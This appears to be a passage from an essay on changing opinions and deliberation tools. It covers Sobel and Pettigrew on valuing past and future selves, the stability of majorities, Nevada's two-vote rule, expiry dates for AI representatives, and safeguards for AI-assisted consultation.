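Sobel argued against the theory that a person's good consists in what a fully informed version of her would want. To compare all the lives she could lead, this version would have to know what living each one is like. Some of that knowledge can't be combined, because living one way may leave a person unable to appreciate another. Sobel considered whether she could try the lives one at a time, lose her memory after each, and get all the memories back at the end. He saw no good reason to trust her judgment after this process.

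A small version of the problem affects opinions on compulsory voting. Such a law would make some people vote, under threat of a fine, with no idea what the parties stand for. Anna learned a great deal during her weekend with experts, so she is no longer in that situation. She can hear other people describe it, but she has lost touch with how the law would feel to them.

Sobel's argument is strongest when people are choosing between whole ways of life. Much of the dispute over compulsory voting concerns ordinary facts, such as how far turnout rises and who pays the fines, and one person can easily know all of these at once. Anna's June answer can be better informed about such facts than her May answer without coming from a perfect standpoint. Sobel's argument rules out only the stronger claim that her June answer shows what she would think if she knew everything.

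### Giving weight to every self

All the views so far treat one of Anna's answers as better than the others, at least for some purpose. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) instead tries to combine what a person values at different times. He writes about personal decisions that may change someone's values, such as whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person should think of herself as a group of her past, present and future selves, and choose on behalf of the whole group.

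In a slightly simplified form, his rule gives each option a the value:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ αᵢ × Uᵢ(a, s)

- P(s) is how likely the person now thinks it is that the world is in state s.
- Uᵢ(a, s) is how much her self at time i values the result of option a in that state.
- αᵢ is the weight of that self. The weights add up to 1.

Only the values come from different times. The beliefs are the ones she holds now.

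Suppose Anna's beliefs about compulsory voting stay the same but her values change, so that the law is worth −2 to her in May, +3 in June and −2 in March, compared with 0 for the present system. If the three months have equal weight, the law's value is (−2 + 3 − 2) / 3, or about −0.3, and she should oppose it. If June has half the weight and the other months a quarter each, its value is −0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and she should support it. She should support the law whenever June has more than 40% of the weight and the other two months share the rest.

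The result is different if only Anna's beliefs about the law's effects changed, and not her values, as in the earlier example where a discussion lowered the law's value to her from 2.5 to −0.5. Averaging identical values changes nothing, so the rule's result depends on her present beliefs. If the law is worth 2.5 to her in June and −0.5 in March, the rule favours it in June and the present system in March.

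That would be a strange result if Anna had simply forgotten the evidence. Pettigrew explains that people usually ignore their past beliefs because they assume their present beliefs already include whatever was worth keeping. That assumption is false when someone has forgotten evidence. He also requires present beliefs to follow from updating on evidence, and Anna's March beliefs would not. In that case, his theory gives her a reason to look up what she knew in June before she decides.

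Deciding how much weight each self should get is the hardest part. In a post on the blog Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew argues that people must give some weight to the future selves their decisions affect, though they may be allowed to favour their present values a little. They may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. His book illustrates this with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a career in music, lost interest, and now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and study, and she would not have her university place without their sacrifices. Pettigrew thinks she can reasonably give their wishes some weight when friends invite her to join a band.

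By the same reasoning, Anna in March may owe something, though probably not much, to the Anna who gave up a weekend in June to study electoral law. Pettigrew discusses an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who denied that anyone can throw books into people's houses and then demand payment for them. Anna in March might likewise say that she never asked for a weekend of briefings. Pettigrew answers that almost every political system relies on some obligations people did not choose, but he leaves open how much obligation a given sacrifice creates.

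As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, being pleased with a choice afterwards does not prove it was the right one. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a high risk of cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she won't wish she had waited. Most people would still tell her to wait. Pettigrew discusses the same worry in a separate article on nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without forcing them. It also means that Anna's satisfaction in June with her new opinion is weak evidence that this opinion should be the one that counts.

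The rule is difficult to use with survey answers, partly because averaging requires all the selves to measure value on the same scale. Pettigrew compares averaging without a common scale to mixing temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Anna learned during the weekend to reserve the top of the scale for policies she would campaign for, a 7 in June may indicate stronger support than a 7 in May.

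The result can also depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the options. In Pettigrew's adoption example, with equal weights, adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. When he splits the outcomes according to whether the child turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, the value of adopting falls to 0 and the advice reverses. He proposes describing the options in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves cares about. For Anna, that means asking about the size of the fine, the exemptions and the "none of the above" option, even if she thought about only one of them in May.

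The weights also depend on how long the law will last. If compulsory voting applied only to a single election in July, June Anna would have to live with it, and her opinion could reasonably outweigh the others. If the law lasts twenty years, nearly all the selves who live under it come later. If Anna keeps the opinion she returned to in March, as the panel surveys suggest most people would, those later selves will mostly oppose the law, and June's share of the weight could easily fall below 40%.

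## How should deliberation tools allow for changing opinions?

A law on compulsory voting can survive Anna's change of mind if enough other people support it at any given time, even if they aren't the same people from year to year. Whether it survives depends on how many people change their minds in each direction and on what the voting rule requires.

### How stable is stable enough?

Suppose 60 of 100 people support the law. Over a year, 15% of the supporters (9 people) turn against it, and 22.5% of the opponents (also 9 people) come to favour it. Support is still 60%, although 18 people have changed sides.

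If only 10% of the opponents change, the law loses 9 supporters and gains 4, so support falls to 55%. At the same rates, it falls to about 51% after the second year and 48% after the third. If s is the share in favour, a the share of supporters who leave and b the share of opponents who join, then:

next year's support = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

Larger majorities shrink faster at the same rates of switching, because they have more supporters to lose and fewer opponents to win over. If 15% of supporters and 10% of opponents switch sides in a year, an agreement with 78% support falls to 68.5% (0.78 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 0.10). Under a rule requiring 75% support, that agreement would fail after one year. It would have needed about 87% support at the start to still meet the rule. If the rule required only a simple majority, starting support of just over 53% would be enough.

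Unanimous agreement is even less likely to last. If each of five people who agree has an independent 15% chance of changing their mind within a year, the chance that all five still agree at the end of it is 0.85⁵, or about 44%.

A group should therefore not expect to keep a supermajority, but requiring one to pass a law means the law can lose some support and still have a majority. At these rates, a law that starts with 78% support keeps a simple majority for four years, and one that starts with 60% keeps it for two. Support may decline more slowly than this. If people's answers vary around a personal baseline, many who stop supporting a law in the first year will support it again in the second.

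Totals alone don't reveal these rates, so designers have to go back to the same people.

### Measuring before, after and months later

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when the same people answered a survey twice, ten days apart, their answers switched sides in 8.1% of cases. A control group allows for such wavering, and for outside events. Suppose support for compulsory voting changes as follows:

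| | Before | Just after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50% | 62% | 55% |
| Control group | 50% | 52% | 53% |

Relative to the control group, the discussion raised support by 10 points at first (12 − 2) and by 2 points after six months (5 − 3). Without the control group, the lasting effect would appear to be 5 points instead of 2. A government that skipped the last survey might think it had permanently gained 10 points of support.

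Asking people whether they have changed their minds is no substitute for comparing their views before and after deliberation. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 181 people in the United States voted on three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage. About half explored a display of other people's positions and recorded experiences. This group reported somewhat more change in their own views than the rest did, though this result was borderline. Policy ratings taken before and after showed no meaningful effect of the display.

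Deliberative polls have used all three surveys and a control group, while the Habermas Machine's designers stopped surveying participants at the end of the session. The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. On a question that splits people evenly, a simple comparison of 500 participants with 500 others has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Narrowing it to two points would take about 4,800 people in each group, plus extra recruits to replace those who don't answer the last survey. A town council can't recruit that many people for every consultation, but a company that runs hundreds of consultations could combine their results.

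Simulating the later survey with language models would be much cheaper, but it isn't reliable yet. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, several established kinds of simulated respondent switched sides about twice as often as real people when they were run on one language model. With a different model, nearly every kind switched less often than real people.

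Simulated discussions have a similar problem. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared human groups with simulations that started from the same opinions. The simulated groups converged more than the human groups on a logic puzzle, but less in a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The classroom comparison is weak evidence because it involved only 20 students. But if the direction of the error varies with the subject, designers can't apply the same correction to every discussion.

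### Asking again before a decision binds

Nevada has a rule like this. Since 1962, citizen-proposed amendments to the state constitution have needed a majority at two general elections in a row. Ballotpedia's *Two-election approval for ballot measures* lists 17 second votes up to 2024. Voters approved 13 of the measures again, but support fell in 14 cases. The average change was a loss of 8.7 points, but three drops of 29 points or more account for much of that, and the median loss was about four points.

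Nevada voters approved two more amendments for the second time in November 2026. Support for requiring voters to prove their identity fell from 73% to 62%, according to Note's *Nevada voters approve restrictive ID measure* (2026). Support for a right to abortion barely changed, from 64% to the 63% reported in Catholic Culture's *Nevada voters approve abortion constitutional amendment*.

Three of the four measures that failed the second vote had won more than 70% in the first. Support for a measure on energy regulation fell from 72% in 2016 to 33% in 2018. A two-thirds requirement at the first vote would have let all three through but blocked the legalization of medical marijuana, which rose from 59% to 65%. A second vote can therefore reveal problems that a high threshold at the first vote would miss.

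The falls do not all reflect changes of mind. Only measures that won the first vote reached a second, so some had probably been lucky the first time. Different people also vote in presidential and midterm years. In one of the three collapses, the state's supreme court had split a measure on term limits into two questions, and voters passed one and rejected the other. Voters may have held the same opinions in 1994 but had no way to express them when the measure was a single question.

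A second vote also gives campaigns more time. Nevadans approved open primaries and ranked-choice voting by nearly six points in 2022, despite vehement opposition from leading politicians in both parties. They rejected the same changes in 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevadans reject open primary, ranked-choice voting ballot measure*. Two more years of argument can leave voters better informed, or just give the better-funded side longer to advertise.

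The rule favours the existing law, because a proposal has to pass two votes and its opponents can block it by winning either one. If a measure has a 70% chance of passing each vote, and the two results are independent, its chance of passing both is 49%. That may be reasonable for a constitution, which is hard to change back, but it seems excessive for a bus timetable. Voters in Florida and North Dakota have rejected proposals for similar rules.

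A deliberation tool could ask people the same question again after a few weeks instead of two years. It should first send them the briefing and the reasons they gave earlier. Otherwise, their answers may change only because they have forgotten what they learned.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date on a consensus statement would stop officials from quoting it long after the participants had changed their minds. How soon it should expire depends on the subject and on how people reached agreement. Panel surveys suggest that opinions on old, familiar issues change slowly, so a statement on abortion might stay accurate for years. A statement on a new technology, or one that people accepted at the end of an absorbing weekend of deliberation, may need checking within months.

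Events can be a better trigger than dates for a new round of deliberation. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies in which a group of citizens decides how organizations may use people's data. Because consent has to be ongoing, a new assembly would meet whenever the technology or the regulations changed. It would have new members, so that the earlier assembly's conclusions did not influence them.

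Reconvening is expensive, and somebody has to decide which changes are big enough to justify it. New members also make the results harder to interpret, because if the second assembly disagrees with the first, opinion may have changed or the two groups may have differed from the start. Sending the first group a short questionnaire at the same time would help distinguish between these explanations.

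Digital representatives need expiry dates even more, because they keep acting when the people they represent are absent. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes models that learn from people's past votes and vote for them when they don't turn up. The paper acknowledges that it assumes stable preferences. If Anna stops voting because she no longer agrees with her old positions, such a model will keep voting for those positions.

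Other proposals rely on people to step in. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) recommends that representatives immediately report each vote and the reasons for it, so that shareholders can correct them. On LiquidFeedback, members delegate their votes to one another. According to *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025), a member can recall a delegation at any time, and the software suspends it on any issue where she acts for herself, so she has to take part but doesn't have to remember to cancel it.

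Habermolt's weekly email also relies on users to step in. Low and colleagues explain that a language model chooses which action to feature by comparing recent actions with the user's stored memory. This can reveal when a representative has acted against that memory, but not when the memory is out of date. If Anna has changed her mind without telling anyone, her representative's actions will still match its memory.

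Designers could give each representative an expiry date, after which it would abstain until its user confirmed her opinions. This would work even if nobody noticed a problem. Suppose interviews show that 2% of users permanently change their minds about a subject each month. About 10% of the representatives would be out of date after five months, and about 22% after a year. A designer who would tolerate 10% could have them expire after five months.

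The drawback is that busy people would no longer be represented if they didn't answer an email. A platform could partly make up for this by sending several reminders and by publishing how many representatives had lapsed and whom they represented.

### Reporting spread and dissent

The percentage of people who support a statement is a poor guide to how long that support will last. Suppose 78 people in 100 accept a statement, but 40 of them rate it only 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. If those 40 each lower their rating by one point, only 38 people will still rate it above the midpoint. If all 78 had rated it 9, they would all still be above the midpoint after a one-point drop. Publishing the spread of ratings would let officials distinguish between these two cases.

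Knowing who disagrees, and why, may also increase what political scientists call losers' consent, the losing side's willingness to accept a decision. Fulay and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. Some participants first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and beliefs. The display mapped each interviewee by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the policy. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could listen to the person's voice. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

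Among people who had not done an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, and those who saw it felt they understood the outcome better. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, though that result was borderline. Among people who had done an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took losing harder. If so, tools that ask people for long, personal contributions may need to do more to keep the losers' trust.

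The experiment couldn't separate the effect of seeing the spread of opinion from the effect of hearing people's stories. To make every participant lose, the researchers chose which profiles to display so that the crowd seemed to oppose whatever that participant supported. Participants came to trust this selective picture of public opinion. Because people can trust a display that is inaccurate, outsiders need access to the underlying votes to check it.

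In follow-up interviews, some participants wanted to vote again after hearing the others. Fulay and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the system has no way to repeal or amend a decision. People on the losing side may accept a decision more easily if they know when the question will come up again.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Its system uses language models to play the people a policy would affect, each with a background and an ethical outlook. These simulated stakeholders debate proposals under formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The system then reports the reasons behind each position and assesses the proposals by several standards, such as the United Nations' development goals.

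However, no real person has taken part. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say the system supports deliberation and should not count as a consultation or a way of making decisions. They add that the later stages can't recover a viewpoint missing from the original list of stakeholders. The paper doesn't test whether officials make better decisions with such a report. But a tool for real participants could borrow the format and list unanswered objections beside each agreed statement.

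Reporting dissent makes a result less convenient for officials, who may prefer a clear recommendation. It can also remind people how divided they are. Fulay and colleagues found that their display made people respect one another more but did not make them significantly more willing to talk to one another.

### Finding agreement and drafting it

Software can look for statements that people on different sides already accept, as Polis does, or it can write new ones, as the Habermas Machine does. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that the first kind of tool supports human deliberation while the second risks replacing it. They want AI to translate, summarize, moderate and ask questions, and to leave the conclusions to the participants. In their view, people learn to understand one another by working out an agreement themselves, and they miss this if a machine writes the agreement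 for them.

If 70% of a group accept a comment that a participant wrote before the discussion, they may well have agreed already, whereas a sentence that a language model wrote afterwards may have helped to create the agreement, as perhaps happened in the Habermas Machine's session on compulsory voting. To help show whether opinions have changed, a tool could label each statement with its origin and ask people what they think of the issue before showing them any draft.

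Still, finding agreement is hard to separate from changing opinions. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people accurately what others thought increased agreement across party lines. They also note that language models' summaries tend to underrepresent minority views and vary with the order of the contributions. Such summaries therefore partly rewrite the opinions they are meant to report.

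Ruling out drafting altogether would sometimes make a group miss a compromise that most of them would accept, because nobody in the group has thought of it and a search through their own comments can't find it. Enríquez and colleagues may also overstate what human deliberation achieves. They cite the follow-up to the Dallas poll as evidence that deliberation lastingly reduces hostility between parties, although most of the gain in warmth had disappeared ten months later.

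### The pull of an existing draft

Once a draft exists, people tend to stay close to it. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which two randomly chosen people revise a text and pass it to another random pair. In the paper's example, a professor writes the first draft of a research lab's rules. Students might suggest only small edits, even if they would like something quite different, because a large edit takes effort and may seem confrontational.

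The model places all possible texts on a line. The two people's ideal texts are at U and V, and the current text is at Oₜ₋₁. Each person states a position somewhere between her ideal and the current text. The strength of the pull is λ, which runs from 0 (no pull) to just under 1. The two then bargain, knowing that the current text will stand if they fail to agree. The new text is:

Oₜ = (1 − λ) × median(U, V, Oₜ₋₁) + λ × Oₜ₋₁

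Suppose the current draft sets the fine for not voting at £20, and the two people want £50 and £80. The median of 20, 50 and 80 is 50, so without any pull towards the current draft they would agree on £50. If the strength of that pull, λ, is 0.6, they settle on 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = £32. If one of them wanted no fine and the other wanted £80, the median would be the current £20, and the draft would not change however strong the pull was.

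Tu and Goel measure the quality of a text by its average distance from people's ideals. They prove that, in the long run, a stronger pull never increases the expected distance and can reduce it, because it keeps any single unusual pair from moving the text far. If people's ideals are spread evenly along the line, the average distance is about 14% greater than for the best possible text without any pull, and less than 2% greater with λ at 0.8. The worst-case guarantee is about 21% whatever the pull.

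The disadvantage is that the first draft keeps its influence for longer. If two groups start from opposite ends of the line and λ is 0.8, their texts will still be at least 32% of the line apart after five rounds, even if the same pairs of people revise both. A tool that allows only one or two revisions would therefore keep most of the first draft's influence and gain little of the long-run benefit.

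The model assumes that people's ideals never change and that the pull towards the existing draft is equally strong for everyone. This pull affects only the positions people state. Someone can therefore sign a text close to the existing draft without having changed her mind, so a tool should ask about her ideal as well as whether she accepts the text. If people's ideals did change during a long process, a strong pull would also make the text slower to reflect those changes.

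Starting from several drafts would show how much the first draft affects the outcome. Enríquez and colleagues likewise recommend offering several options, because a single recommendation can become an anchor. But participants would have more to read, and the group might end up with two acceptable texts and no obvious way to choose between them.

### Safeguards for different uses

Few organizations would have the resources to take all of these measures every time, and many uses don't need them. The table lists a suggested minimum for three common uses.

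| Use | How long opinions need to last | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping opinion | Until the survey closes | The date, the spread of answers and a description of who took part |
| Advising officials | Until officials act on the advice | A control group, a second survey of at least some participants, the dissenters' reasons and an expiry date |
| Binding decisions | For as long as the decision is hard to reverse | A vote open to everyone affected, a second vote if reversal would be difficult, and a date for review |

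Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models away from formal decisions and use them mainly in the public discussion beforehand. Similarly, the people Fulay and colleagues interviewed accepted AI for collecting and summarizing opinions, but not for making the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

If a council adopts every statement that its mediator produces, those statements bind residents in practice, even if the council calls them advice. The safeguards should therefore depend on what officials usually do with the results.

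The design of deliberation tools should also depend on how easily a decision can be undone. A town could try compulsory voting at one local election, with a small fine, and let the rule lapse unless residents voted to renew it. By that second vote, they would know who had paid the fines and whether turnout had risen. Some would change their minds as a result, and the second vote would count their new opinions.
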